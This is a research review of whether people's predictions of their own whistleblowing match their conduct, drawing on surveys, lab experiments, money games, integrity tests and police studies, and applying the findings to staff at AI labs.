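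Oelrich then examined which factors were associated with reporting, and the results were largely the same for both groups. People who were more afraid of retaliation were less likely to have reported, or to say they would. People whose companies had more compliance measures were more likely to. (He counted a compliance officer, a code of conduct, training, and two likely consequences for a colleague caught taking a bribe.) Gender, rank and length of service made no significant difference in either group. The groups differed on age, with older employees more inclined to say they would report but no more likely to have done so. The general pattern held when he allowed for differences between the countries, although Russians were less inclined than Germans to report an imagined crime.

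This agreement is strong evidence against dismissing scenario research altogether. A researcher with only the hypothetical answers would have identified both factors associated with actual reporting and wrongly added only one other, age. The 2005 review suggested that intention and action have different causes, but it had to compare studies that asked different questions of different populations. When the questions matched, most of the disagreement disappeared, including the odd result for retaliation.

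The two groups differed more in how much each factor mattered. Each extra point of fear on a five-point scale was associated with a score 0.32 lower among people with a real case, or about an 8 percentage point lower chance of reporting, but only 0.08 lower among people with an imagined case. Each extra compliance measure raised the score by 0.59 in the first group and 0.30 in the second. Oelrich concludes that people answering a hypothetical question underestimate the influence of both fear and compliance measures.

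Oelrich's evidence for a difference between real and hypothetical cases is stronger for fear than for compliance. Answers about real cases could only be 1 or 5, so they were more spread out (a standard deviation of 1.98, against 1.14), and this alone makes any effect look bigger. Dividing by the standard deviation gives similar effects for compliance, 0.30 in real cases and 0.26 in hypothetical ones. For fear it gives −0.16 and −0.07, so the effect is still more than twice as large in real cases. When Oelrich checked his results with another statistical method, the difference for compliance disappeared. The difference for fear remained when he left out the undecided, but not when he kept only the people who had answered "very likely" or "very unlikely".

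Even the result for fear depends on memory. Oelrich asked people with a real case what they had feared before they decided whether to report it, which is a better question than what they fear now. But people who kept quiet about a fraud have a motive to remember being afraid, because fear is a better excuse than indifference. One of the three questions on his fear scale also asked whether they doubted that anyone would investigate the case thoroughly, so the scale measures more than fear of punishment.

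Compliance measures were associated with more reporting but not with less fear of the consequences. A lab that appoints a compliance officer and trains its staff might therefore receive more reports while its employees remain just as afraid.

### Following the same people over time

Oelrich compared two groups of people, so his survey can't show whether the people who say they would report are the ones who later do. Bjørkelo and Bye propose a design that could, in which researchers would survey a very large workforce and pick out employees who had recently seen wrongdoing but had not yet decided what to do. They would ask these employees about their attitudes, the pressure they felt from others, how much control they thought they had and what they intended to do, and later ask what each had done.

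Bjørkelo and Bye point to a Norwegian survey that asked the same people about whistleblowing, bullying and sexual harassment in three waves. The national statistics office matched the answers and gave the researchers anonymous data. This arrangement addresses an objection researchers often raise, that surveying the same people over time is impractical because it requires keeping track of people who want to stay anonymous. The response rate was 56.4% in the first wave and 70% in the second.

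The bigger obstacle is sample size. If researchers approached 10,000 employees and had the same response rates, and 2% of those who answered were in the middle of such a decision, they would get 5,640 answers and 113 undecided observers, of whom 79 would answer again. With 79 people, chance can move a correlation by about 0.2 in either direction. That margin is small enough to distinguish the doubtful 0.05 for whistleblowing from the 0.53 that Sheeran found for intentions in general. Anthropic, with about 5,300 employees, would supply only about 42 people, so a study of AI labs would need several companies to take part. The first interview might also prompt some people to report who otherwise wouldn't have.

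### Staff of AI labs

No sound survey yet shows how many employees of the leading AI labs trust their employer's reporting channels. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders with concerns, has designed a survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it. It is open to any employee of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta. The questions cover awareness of concerns, barriers to speaking up and the channels for disclosure, and AIWI has promised a report.

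AIWI has to verify that respondents work at a lab without finding out who they are. To do this, it controls how respondents are recruited, asks small questions that only an insider could answer, and checks for inconsistent answers. Respondents don't have to name their employer, which protects them but limits what AIWI can say about any single company.

Such a survey will also attract some kinds of people more than others. If 30% of lab staff distrust their internal channels and are three times as likely as their colleagues to fill in a questionnaire from a whistleblowing charity, 56% of the respondents will express distrust. The bias could run the other way if the most frightened employees don't open the link.

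The existing evidence consists mostly of quotations. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier anonymous survey by AIWI, then called OAISIS, in which employees either did not know of any channels or were afraid to use them. The full numbers were to be published later. One employee thought an anonymous disclosure to journalists might work best for an urgent and serious concern, but would have preferred a more structured channel. Another knew of no way to report to the government and believed that doing so would breach a confidentiality agreement. A third expected official channels to lead to "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". *Call on AI companies*, a post from AIWI's campaign for labs to publish their whistleblowing policies, uses the same sentence, so the two are not independent evidence.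 Still, the testimony is useful because it shows that some staff don't know where to go, an obstacle that surveys about fear can miss.

TIME describes a similar collection of private concerns, which the firm Gladstone gathered from unnamed lab employees. One employee worried that their lab had a "lax approach to safety". Accounts from people who seek out an interviewer can show that such worries exist, but not how common they are.

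Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, reports on a study in which 82% of AI workers kept quiet about safety concerns in meetings because they feared for their reputation. Most people who work with AI are not employed by a frontier lab, and someone who says nothing in a meeting may still write to her manager afterwards, so the 82% is not comparable with the 36% of observers in ECI's survey who reported to nobody. The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* describes doctoral research in which workplace culture kept engineers from acting on risks they recognised. The researchers plan to test this finding in a larger survey.

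## Experiments that compare predicted with actual whistleblowing

A survey can't show what someone would have done in a situation she never faced. Experiments can provide better evidence by putting some people in the situation, describing it to others, and comparing what the first group does with what the second group predicts.

In 2012 the psychologists Piero Bocchiaro, Philip Zimbardo and Paul Van Lange published what they believed was the first laboratory experiment on whistleblowing. Nearly two thirds of the students who only read about the experiment's scenario said they would report it, but fewer than one in ten of those who faced it did.

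### The Amsterdam experiment

The researchers recruited 160 students at VU University Amsterdam for €7 or course credit, and later dropped 11 who had suspected a trick. A stern, formally dressed experimenter met each student and asked for the names of a few fellow students. He then described a study he said he had run in Rome, in which six people were completely isolated, unable to see or hear anything. All six had panicked, some had hallucinated, and two had asked to stop, but he had carried on because stopping would have spoiled his data. He now wanted to repeat the study on students, and a university committee was deciding whether to allow it.

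He asked the student to write a message persuading the people she had named to take part, and mentioned that there might be paid work of this kind later. After leaving her alone for three minutes to think, he took her to a second room with a computer, a mailbox and some of the committee's forms. The message had to include at least two of the words "exciting", "incredible", "great" and "superb", and it could not mention any negative effects. A student who thought the research was unethical could tick a box on a form and post it anonymously. The experimenter then left her alone for seven minutes.

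A separate group of 138 students at the same university read a detailed description of the experiment and said what they would do and what the average student there would do.

| | Obey | Refuse, without reporting | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted for oneself (138 students) | 3.6% | 31.9% | 64.5% |
| Predicted for the average student | 18.8% | 43.9% | 37.3% |
| Actual conduct (149 students) | 76.5% | 14.1% | 9.4% |

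The students predicted their peers' conduct better than their own, but they still expected four times as many reports as there were. Of the 149 students, 123 (83%) wrote a message to people they knew recommending an experiment they had just heard was frightening. Only 14 reported the experimenter, and nine of those had also written the message.

The experiment's design may explain part of the gap. The committee was already reviewing the research, so a student could reasonably have assumed that it knew the risks. The description also presented reporting as an option to its readers, while students in the room had to think of using the forms themselves. The researchers suspect that many of the students who refused never considered doing more. These students tended to avoid eye contact with the experimenter and showed little interest in their surroundings. Similarly, an AI researcher who resigns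 over a danger and tells nobody why has stopped taking part but left the danger in place.

The researchers also gave the students a personality questionnaire covering six broad traits, including conscientiousness and honesty. None of the traits differed significantly between those who obeyed, refused and reported, and neither did gender or a measure of how much they cared about other people's payoffs. But only 14 students blew the whistle, compared with 114 who obeyed, so the study could reliably detect only large differences in a trait, of about 0.8 standard deviations or more. The researchers say they would have needed more than 250 participants.

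### How many of those who say yes would report

If the two groups were alike, their results can be combined to limit the share of people who say they would report and then do. If 1,000 such students made a prediction and then faced the request, about 645 would say they would report, and 94 would do it. Even if all 94 came from the 645, only 14.6% of those who said yes would have reported, and the true share could be as low as zero.

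| Who the 94 reporters are | Share of yes-sayers who report | Share of the others who report | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All had said yes | 14.6% | 0% | 0.24 |
| The same share of each group | 9.4% | 9.4% | 0 |
| None had said yes | 0% | 26.5% | −0.43 |

The Amsterdam results fit all three rows equally well because no student both made a prediction and faced the request. The experiment therefore provides strong evidence about the level of reporting but none about ranking. The ceiling is also approximate because only 14 students reported. Allowing for chance, the true reporting rate could be between about 6% and 15%, and the ceiling between about 9% and 24%.

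If five employees know of a danger and each decides independently whether to report it, the students' predictions imply a 99% chance that at least one will, compared with 39% based on their actual conduct.

Asking people what they would do and then observing the same people would show whether their predictions rank them correctly by how likely they are to report. But the question might reveal the experiment, or prompt people to report to be consistent with their answer. Szekeres, Halperin and colleagues partly avoided these problems in *The aversive bystander effect whereby egalitarian bystanders overestimate the confrontation of prejudice* (2023). In most of their four experiments, which involved 1,116 people in the United States and Hungary, they first measured how strongly each person was committed to avoiding prejudice. In a later session, they randomly assigned people to witness prejudice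 or to imagine witnessing it.

In the American version of the task, participants watched an online quiz in which a white player eliminated a black player who was not the weakest. The white player then sent the participant a message saying that "they" were not good at these things. Participants could reply, but they expected to play alongside him next, so objecting might have had consequences for them. Across the experiments, people with stronger egalitarian values were more likely to say they would object, but they were no more likely to do it. Uncertainty about how to respond seemed to explain part of this gap. Although the finding concerns values rather than promises, it gives reason to doubt that the people who sound most principled in an interview will be the ones who speak up.

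### Obedience, harassment and racism

*On the dynamics of disobedience* (Bocchiaro and Zimbardo, 2017) reports a similar experiment with 600 students at the University of Palermo. This time the experimenter said openly that he put his career above other people's safety. The students had no way to report him, so the experiment measured only refusal. Random assignment made the groups more comparable than in Amsterdam. Of the 100 students who read about the request, 86% said they would refuse it, while 21% of the 100 who faced it alone actually refused.

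The other 400 students faced the same request with one thing changed. When two other students, both actors, objected and refused in front of them, 76% refused. When the experimenter only mentioned that the previous student had refused, 26% refused, too close to 21% to count as a difference. The refusal rate was 59% when he also asked them to attend a series of long meetings, and 42% when they had just turned down a professor who wanted them to testify falsely against a colleague.

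Some of those who refused had no moral objection. One thought the research was valuable but didn't want to go to the meetings, and another would have written the message if the two actors hadn't objected. Students who obeyed scored about a third of a standard deviation higher on a scale of authoritarian attitudes. The Amsterdam experiment was too small to detect a difference of that size. Bocchiaro and Zimbardo warn that the question "What would you do?" may have hinted that something was wrong, which would inflate the 86%.

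The best-known forecast of this kind was about Stanley Milgram's experiments of the 1960s, in which an experimenter told people to give a stranger what seemed to be increasingly strong electric shocks. Psychiatrists predicted that 1% would give the maximum shock, but 65% did. As in Palermo, other people's conduct had a large effect. 92% gave the maximum shock after watching someone else do it, while 90% refused after seeing several others rebel.

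Obedience was lower in an earlier experiment, *Defying unjust authority* (Bocchiaro and Zimbardo, 2010). The experimenter ordered people to make increasingly hostile comments to someone who kept failing a task, and only 30% followed the orders to the end. The size of the gap between prediction and conduct therefore depends on the request, and the Amsterdam figures are not a general rate.

Woodzicka and LaFrance (2001), in *Real Versus Imagined Gender Harassment*, studied a situation closer to working life. They advertised a research assistant job, and 50 women came for interviews. A male interviewer asked 25 of them three harassing questions, including whether people found them desirable. Another 197 women read about such an interview and said how they would react.

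Of the women who imagined the interview, 68% said they would refuse to answer at least one of the questions and 16% said they would walk out. None of the 25 women who were actually interviewed did either. Nine of them asked the interviewer why he wanted to know, mostly at the end, when he invited questions. None reported him to a supervisor, but only 6% of the women who imagined the interview had said they would, and at that rate there would be a 21% chance of no reports among 25 women. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people overestimate how readily they will confront someone, but almost no evidence about reporting.

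Fear may explain why the women stayed polite. Of those who imagined the interview, 27% expected to feel angry, the most common prediction, and only 2% expected to feel afraid. Of those who went through it, 16% felt angry and 40% felt some fear, and the more afraid they were, the less they confronted the interviewer. This is the hot-cold empathy gap in a setting where the interviewer controls a job.

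Kerry Kawakami and colleagues found a similar pattern with racism in 2009. In their experiment, described by Yong (2009) in *People overestimate their reactions to racism*, volunteers sat in a waiting room with two actors, one white and one black. The black man bumped the white man's knee on his way out, and in some sessions the white man then made a racist remark about him. Each volunteer later chose one of the two as a partner for a word task. Of the people who only heard about the incident, 10–20% expected to choose the white man, but 63% of those who had been in the room chose him. According to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Why racial prejudice persists*, over half of the participants were not white, and the non-white participants preferred him just as often.

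Kawakami's team also showed some people a video of the incident filmed from the volunteer's point of view, but their predictions were no better. This is a reason not to rely too heavily on FeldmanHall and colleagues' finding that detailed descriptions produce more accurate answers. In York University's *Study finds reactions to racism not as strong as we think*, co-author Elizabeth Dunn suggests that witnesses may calm themselves by reinterpreting the remark as a joke. An employee who sees an alarming test result can do much the same by deciding that the test was probably faulty.

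### When people behave better than they predict

In some other experiments, people behaved better than predicted. Teper, Inzlicht and Page-Gould found that students cheated on far fewer sums than others in their position had predicted. Their main comparison involved only 39 students, but a follow-up by Teper, Tullett and colleagues, *Perceptions of Affect Shape the Gap Between Moral Behaviors and Moral Forecasts*, also found less cheating than predicted.

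*Published in JESP* (Urban, 2024) reports that Simen Bø and Hallgeir Sjåstad then repeated the test online with 1,839 people in Canada and 1,381 in the United States. In both countries, people overestimated how much others would cheat by about 0.7 standard deviations. The effect disappeared when Bø and Sjåstad used a different test of honesty, the "mind game", in which only the participant knows whether an answer is true. They also tried and failed to correct people's forecasts. The result is therefore solid for one task, but nobody yet knows how many others it applies to.

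One possible explanation is that the students could be honest by doing nothing, but a 2018 experiment with mice counts against that as a general rule. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Make Different Moral Choices in Imagined Versus Real-Life Situations* describes how participants decided whether to press a button that would divert an electric shock from five mice to one. People who only imagined the choice were twice as likely to do nothing as people who believed that real mice were in front of them. Here, too, participants' stated values were unrelated to what they did in the laboratory, although they matched their answers to the imaginary version.

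Pressure from another person is a more promising explanation. Doing the right thing meant defying someone in charge in Amsterdam, in Palermo and in the job interview, but not in the experiments with the sums and the mice. Pressure can't fully explain the results, because in the experiment by FeldmanHall and colleagues, participants who kept money at the cost of shocks to a stranger also behaved worse than predicted, with nobody pressing them. Still, whistleblowing nearly always means going against someone, so the experiments in which people overestimated themselves resemble it more closely.

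### Whistleblowing games with real money

Economists have instead paid people according to their choices, so that reporting can cost them money. In *Motivating Whistleblowers*, Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2017) had 324 students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, play members of firms or of the public. Each firm had a manager and two employees, who began with team tasks meant to build loyalty. The employees then earned money for themselves and for a shared fund by adding numbers. The manager could double the fund by solving at least eight of 12 harder problems, or by "breaking the law", which took $1 from each of six members of the public. Each employee received a quarter of the fund and so benefited from the crime.

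Employees had to decide in advance whether they would report a manager who broke the law. Reporting cost the employee $2.50 and the manager $7. In some sessions the employee also received a $5 reward for reporting, for a net gain of $2.50. Butler and colleagues also varied whether the public knew that the crime had cost them money and whether the public could send a whistleblower a smiling or frowning face.

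| Share of employees who chose to report | Public unaware of its loss | Public aware of its loss |
|---|---|---|
| No reward, no faces | 21% | 25% |
| No reward, faces | 6% | 22% |
| Reward, no faces | 61% | 19% |
| Reward, faces | 31% | 55% |

Overall, a third of the employees chose to report. Across all groups, 12 of 64 employees (19%) reported without a reward and 36 of 80 (45%) with one. Some people were willing to pay to report a crime that benefited them, while more than half of those offered a reward turned down free money and stayed loyal or uninvolved. Each figure in the table is based on only 14 to 28 people, so the exact percentages mean little.

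Among employees who could earn a reward, the faces cut reporting by half when the public didn't know it had lost anything, and nearly tripled reporting when it did. Butler and colleagues think employees expected to look like snitches in the first case and heroes in the second. Warning about an AI model that hasn't yet hurt anybody is closer to the first case, because the public has no loss to thank the whistleblower for preventing.

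A binding choice made in advance is stronger evidence than a survey answer but weaker evidence than actual whistleblowing. The employees decided calmly, at a computer, before they knew whether there was anything to report. The computer paid out for only one of the experiment's four stages and carried out only one of the two employees' decisions, so choosing to report cost at most 31 cents on average. Only three of the 72 firms had a whistleblower whose report took effect.

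Butler and colleagues also review other games. Schmolke and Utikal found in 2016 that even modest rewards increased reporting. In bribery games run by Abbink and Wu, rewards combined with amnesty strongly deterred illegal deals between people who met once, but had a limited effect on people who dealt with each other repeatedly, as colleagues at an AI lab do. These games show how rewards and amnesty affect conduct. To measure how far people mispredict their own conduct, they would also have needed a group that only imagined playing.

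### From students to a researcher with millions in equity

Daniel Kokotajlo stood to lose nearly $2 million when he refused OpenAI's terms, about 800,000 times what reporting cost a student in Santa Barbara. The game's results can't be extrapolated to a loss that large. The reward improved an employee's payoff by $5 and raised reporting by 26 percentage points. If the effect were linear, a cost of about $6 would stop all reporting, yet people have blown the whistle even when it ended their careers. Whistleblowers' motives are also hard to reproduce in a game. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) identifies only one case out of 30 in which a financial reward might have been the whistleblower's sole motive.

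The experiments with almost nothing at stake are more informative about AI labs. Students in Amsterdam had nothing to lose by anonymously reporting a man they had just met and had no reason to be loyal to, but 91% of them didn't report him. Threats to equity therefore can't be the only reason people stay quiet. Even if a lab cancelled every non-disparagement clause and let former staff sell their shares freely, its employees would still have to contradict someone in authority while unsure whether it was their place.

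A lab researcher has advantages that the students lacked. The danger may be far more serious than an unpleasant experiment, and she can judge it as an expert. She also has months to decide instead of ten minutes, and can consult a lawyer. A 9.4% chance of reporting each month would give her a 69% chance of reporting within a year if the months were independent, but they wouldn't be. Refusing one improper request doubled the share of students in Palermo who refused the next, and going along with one may make the next easier to accept.

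What colleagues do in front of a researcher probably influences her most. In the Palermo experiment, students' refusals of a request rose from 21% to 76% when two people in the same room objected, while news that an absent student had refused made no clear difference. The students were not deciding whether to report the request, and none of them had shares to lose. Even so, two teammates who object in a meeting are more likely to sway a researcher than news that someone in another department has resigned.

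## Integrity tests: what they measure and what they predict

A lab could also try to hire people who are more likely to report a danger. Employers have long used integrity tests to pick out honest applicants, mostly for jobs in shops, where the main worry is theft. No publisher seems to have checked whether such a test predicts whistleblowing, but the research on how well the tests predict theft and other misconduct gives some idea of how much they could help.

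### From the polygraph to the questionnaire

Until 1988 many American employers screened job applicants with the polygraph, or lie detector, which records blood pressure, pulse, breathing and sweating while an examiner asks questions. According to FindLaw, a legal information site, examiners gave about four million polygraph tests a year, 70–80% of them to job applicants. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act barred most private employers from using the polygraph on applicants, and they turned to written tests. By 1990 about 6,000 organisations were giving up to five million written tests a year.

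Written integrity tests date back to the 1920s, according to *The Use of Integrity Tests for Pre-Employment Screening* (1990), a report by the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of the US Congress. The psychologist Paul Sackett places the development of the early tests inside the polygraph industry, in the 1960s and 1970s, and researchers used the polygraph to check them. *Attitudinal Correlates of Employee Integrity* (Terris, 1985) compared 470 applicants' attitudes to theft, violence and illegal drugs with what they admitted in a polygraph examination. But a polygraph registers stress, whatever its cause, and the Office of Technology Assessment points out that nobody had shown it to be accurate enough for hiring. Similar answers on paper and to an examiner may only show how much an applicant is willing to admit.

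Another kind of test came from personality research. *Your Cheating Heart*, an article from the human resources association SHRM, describes how recruiters for the department store Bloomingdale's asked Harrison Gough, then a doctoral student, for a way to spot applicants who might cheat, lie or steal. He gave them some questions from a general personality inventory he was developing.

### What the questions ask

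An overt integrity test contains direct questions about dishonesty. An applicant might have to say whether taking a pen home from work is stealing, how many of the people she knows would never steal, and how easy it is to get away with theft. The purpose of a personality-based test is hidden from the applicant, who typically answers questions about how often she makes her bed, whether she likes taking chances and how often she blushes.

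Overt tests also cover other people's thefts. According to Sackett, they ask how severely the applicant would punish theft, which excuses for it she accepts and what she has taken herself. Some tests add questions about loyalty among thieves, such as whether a worker should cover for a colleague who steals. *Can Employee Integrity Tests Identify Reliable Workers?* (Harrison, 2022) gives the example of asking whether the applicant would turn in a co-worker caught stealing. In a sample report, Self Management Group, which sells such tests, infers from a candidate's answers that she would probably report a theft to a superior.

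An overt test score therefore partly reflects a stated intention to report, given by an applicant who wants a job and can guess the right answer. With no job at stake, nine in ten employees also told Gallup they would report, so asking applicants whether they would do so can probably identify only the few who say they would not.

### How well the tests predict misconduct

A validity coefficient is the correlation between test scores and some later behaviour, and it can vary greatly depending on which behaviour researchers choose and how they measure it. The best-known review, *Meta-Analysis of Integrity Tests* (Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt, 1992), pooled 665 coefficients, many of them from test publishers' unpublished reports. It appeared in a journal the next year as *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities*. *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests* (Van Iddekinge,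 Roth and colleagues, 2012) pooled 104 studies that met stricter standards and came from publishers and independent researchers in similar numbers.

| Behaviour compared with test scores | 1992 review | 2012 review |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| Misconduct that people admitted themselves | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Misconduct measured in other ways | 0.32 | 0.15 (employee records), 0.11 (other people's reports) |
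| Leaving the job | not estimated | 0.09 |

"Misconduct" here covers absence, lateness, drug use, violence and breaking company rules as well as theft. Overt tests, which publishers designed to catch thieves, predict misconduct in general better than they predict theft. Ones and colleagues estimated a validity of 0.13 for theft and 0.39 for misconduct in general, based on studies that gave the tests to applicants and later checked for theft or other misconduct without relying on confessions.

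The figure employers hear most often is 0.41, the correlation Ones and colleagues give between integrity test scores and supervisors' ratings of job performance. It comes from 23 studies that tested 6,674 applicants and collected the ratings later. The correlation in those studies averaged 0.25 before two standard corrections. The first adjusts for disagreement between supervisors, whose ratings of the same worker correlate at only about 0.52. Dividing 0.25 by the square root of 0.52 gives 0.35. The second adjusts for the narrower range of scores among people hired than among all applicants, which raises the figure to 0.41. An employer who compares scores with actual ratings will see a correlation closer to 0.25.

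A small correlation can still matter to an employer. The Office of Technology Assessment examined five studies that compared test scores with detected theft, or something close to it, among people hired regardless of their scores. In the largest study, the employer later dismissed 91 of 3,790 workers for dishonesty. It dismissed 3.4% of those who had failed the test and 1.0% of those who had passed. Workers who failed were thus more than three times as likely to lose their jobs for dishonesty, although the correlation works out to only 0.08. But the employer found no dishonesty by 97% of those who failed. Across the five studies, that share ranged from 73% to 97%.

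The agency concluded that the research neither clearly supported nor clearly refuted the claim that the tests predict dishonesty. In *Integrity Testing*, Jones, Arnold and Harris (1991) replied that the agency's report could mislead businesses and lawmakers. The figures for people who failed do make the tests look less accurate than they are, because most thieves are never caught. Suppose 200 of 1,000 employees steal and the employer catches 20 of them. A perfect test would fail all 200 thieves and no one else, yet 90% of them would appear honest, and the correlation between scores and detected theft would be only 0.29.

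### Why the newer estimates are lower

In the 2012 review, the validity for job performance was 0.27 in studies by test publishers and 0.12 in all other studies. One possible reason is that publishers have little incentive to release disappointing results. Ones and colleagues had found almost no difference between published and unpublished studies, but that doesn't rule out this explanation, because studies that publishers withheld would be in neither group. *Integrity Tests Predict Counterproductive Work Behaviors and Job Performance Well* (Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt, 2012), a reply to the review, argues that a gap between publishers and others doesn't prove bias. Such a gap could have other causes, such as publishers being better at matching a test to a job.

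Self-reports inflate the validity of integrity tests because someone who hides her thefts on the test will probably hide them from the researcher too. Suppose that 50 of 100 applicants have stolen from an employer. Half of these 50 express lenient views of theft, fail the test and admit what they took. The other 25 lie both times. Scores then correlate perfectly with admissions, but their correlation with actual theft is 0.58. Employee records avoid this inflation, but they understate validity because they miss most misconduct. The true validity for misconduct is probably between the 0.15 found with records and the 0.42 found with self-reports.

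The two sides also disagree about which studies should count. Replying to their critics in *The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency* (2012), Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues report that only about 30% of the older studies they could obtain met their standards. Some types of study they excluded gave very high values, up to 0.80 for those that used polygraph results. Ones and colleagues object that the newer review covered only part of the evidence and included some scales that are not integrity tests. In *Test Publishers' Perspective on "An Updated Meta-Analysis"* (2012), written for the publishers, Harris, Jones and colleagues complain that the review left out laboratory experiments and studies of whether a company's losses fall after it starts testing.

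Sackett and Schmitt (2012), in *On Reconciling Conflicting Meta-Analytic Findings Regarding Integrity Test Validity*, tried to reconcile two conflicting reviews by comparing only the studies that tested applicants, measured their behaviour later and didn't rely on self-reports. The results still differed. Sackett and Schmitt concluded that neither the exclusions nor the statistical corrections probably explained the difference, and they couldn't identify the cause because neither review had published a full list of its data.

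In 2022 Sackett and three colleagues re-examined the validity of most common hiring methods. For integrity tests, they averaged two reviews' estimates for job performance, 0.44 and 0.18, because they had no grounds for preferring either. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the result as 0.31, down from an earlier estimate of 0.41. Sackett and colleagues also found that validity varied widely between workplaces, with a true validity below 0.05 in about one in ten.

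Few of these studies involved jobs like those at an AI lab. Ones and colleagues found a high validity (0.68) for predicting misconduct in the most complex jobs, but the estimate comes from 21 coefficients and 2,246 people. They had expected the tests to work worse in such jobs, and they call their explanation for the result speculative.

### Faking and coaching

OPM's *Integrity/Honesty Tests*, a guide from the US government's personnel office, warns that some types of question are so transparent that applicants can easily fake their answers. In 1996 the psychologists George Alliger, Scott Lilienfeld and Krystin Mitchell tested this by coaching some people on how to do well, which raised scores on an overt test but not on a personality-based one. This makes sense because it is much easier to guess the answer an employer wants to a question about stealing than to a personality question, such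 as one about blushing.

Ones and colleagues answer that applicants in their review had a strong incentive to fake, yet the applicants' scores still predicted how supervisors later rated them. That is good evidence that faking doesn't make the tests useless. But a correlation across all applicants can hide faking among the highest scorers, who get the jobs. If ten of 100 applicants learn the ideal answers and the employer hires the top 30, those ten take a third of the places, even if the test ranks the other 90 as well as before.

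Overt tests can also penalise honest answers. The Office of Technology Assessment observes that admitting a past theft is itself honest, and that someone who lied on a first test and then reformed could score lower on a second by telling the truth. This is a serious drawback for a lab that wants staff who volunteer unwelcome information.

### Following rules and defying an employer

Even an integrity test that nobody could fake might select the wrong people. Coyne argues in his doctoral thesis, *Factors impacting on the design, development and use*, that these tests measure employee compliance rather than honesty. Some of the questions support him. The Office of Technology Assessment quotes one that asks how much applicants dislike being told what to do, and another that asks whether they would never talk back to a boss or a teacher.

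Whistleblowers have to challenge their bosses, so an employee who never steals, arrives on time and does as her manager says may be very unlikely to tell a regulator that the manager has hidden a test result. The extroverted, domineering whistleblowers Bjørkelo and Bye describe don't fit the usual picture of a compliant worker.

The outcomes used to validate the tests make the problem worse. The Office of Technology Assessment mentions some definitions of workplace deviance that include taking part in strikes, and some validity studies compared scores with the number of grievances employees had filed. Supervisors may also give poor ratings to employees who dissent, such as an engineer who keeps objecting to a rushed release. If a publisher adjusts a test to predict such ratings better, the test becomes slightly more likely to reject people like her.

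A tendency to follow rules can also make employees more likely to report. If the rules require staff to report dangers and specify whom to contact, a conscientious employee may report one because it is part of her job. Rule-following and reporting conflict most when the company wants staff to stay silent.

Honesty-humility is a more promising measure than compliance. This personality trait is the tendency to be fair and genuine with others even when one could exploit them without consequences. Fischer and Gollwitzer (2025), in *Personality Effects on Two Types of Whistleblowing Decisions*, tested whether it predicts reporting. They gave 724 people a 60-question personality inventory covering honesty-humility and five other traits. A week later, they asked them to imagine being a doctor in an overcrowded hospital that was cutting costs and discharging patients very early. Participants chose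 whether to disclose this and, if so, whether to tell someone inside or outside the hospital.

People with more honesty-humility were not significantly more likely to say they would disclose. One extra point on the five-point scale multiplied the odds of disclosing by an estimated 1.30, which would raise an 80% chance to 84%, with a margin of error from 78% to 88%. All six traits together explained about 3% of the variation in people's choices. Answers to four questions about how wrong the hospital's practice was predicted those choices about as well as the whole inventory, with a correlation of 0.20. Personality made no significant difference in the Amsterdam experiment either.

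Honesty-humility did predict the choice of channel. Each extra point multiplied the odds of choosing an internal channel over an external one by 1.57, which would raise a 50% chance to 61%. Fischer and Gollwitzer had not predicted this in their preregistration, but the result was strong by the strict standard they had set. If it also holds for real conduct, a lab that hired for this trait would get staff who prefer to report dangers to management, which is useful if management will listen but not if management is the source of the problem.

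The study measured only stated intentions. It also used only one scenario, and Fischer and Gollwitzer suspect that some traits matter more for health risks than for, say, financial wrongdoing.

### A worked example with few reporters

Suppose someone did develop a test for whistleblowing, with a validity of 0.3. That is optimistic, because it is about the validity Sackett and colleagues give for job performance, which integrity tests have been used to predict for decades. Suppose also that a lab has 1,000 applicants, 10% of whom would report a serious danger, and hires the 300 with the highest scores.

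| How the lab chooses 300 people | Hired, would report | Hired, would stay silent | Rejected, would have reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 30 (10%) | 270 | 70 |
| By test, 0.3 with the underlying tendency to report | 50 (17%) | 250 | 50 |
| By test, 0.3 between being hired and reporting | 71 (24%) | 229 | 29 |

The answer depends on what the 0.3 describes. In the last row, it is the correlation between whether someone scored in the top 300 and whether they would report, both treated as yes-or-no facts. If *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of applicants the lab hires and *r* the validity, the share of new staff who would report is *b* + *r*√(*b*(1 − *b*)(1 − *s*)/*s*), which here is 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.458, or about 24%. The middle row assumes that test scores and the tendency to report both follow a bell curve, and that only the 10% with the strongest tendency would report. Psychologists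 usually make this assumption when they calculate the benefits of a hiring test. The result is 17%, or 13% if the validity is 0.15, the figure for misconduct in employee records.

Either way, at least three quarters of the people who passed would stay silent, mainly because the base rate is low. Even a perfect test could fill only 100 of the 300 places with people who would report.

The test would still improve the odds that somebody reports. If five of the new employees learned of a danger and decided independently, the chance of at least one report would rise from 41% to 60% in the middle row and 74% in the last. But the lab would have to reject 70% of applicants on this score alone, which is unrealistic when it is competing for a few hundred specialists.

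Testing would also harm people who fail. Ones and colleagues point out that an employer with more applicants than jobs has to reject some good people however it chooses, and that a valid test reduces the number of mistakes. That is true for the employer, but the Office of Technology Assessment warns that an honest applicant who fails a test with consistent scores will keep failing it, and that failing carries more stigma than a low mark in mathematics. If the leading labs all used the same whistleblowing test, a wrong result could shut a capable researcher out of the field.

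### Police officers and the duty to report

Police forces have used both surveys and staged tests of integrity, and officers often have a formal duty to report each other's misconduct. In *The Measurement of Police Integrity* (2000), the criminologist Carl Klockars and colleagues gave 3,235 officers from 30 US agencies short descriptions of 11 kinds of misconduct. The officers rated how serious each was and how willing they and their fellow officers would be to report it.

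Most of the police officers surveyed said they would report an officer who stole from a crime scene or took a bribe from a speeding driver. Most said they would not report one who accepted free meals or holiday gifts, ran a security business off duty, or covered up a colleague's drunk-driving accident. The more serious they considered the conduct, the more willing they were to report it.

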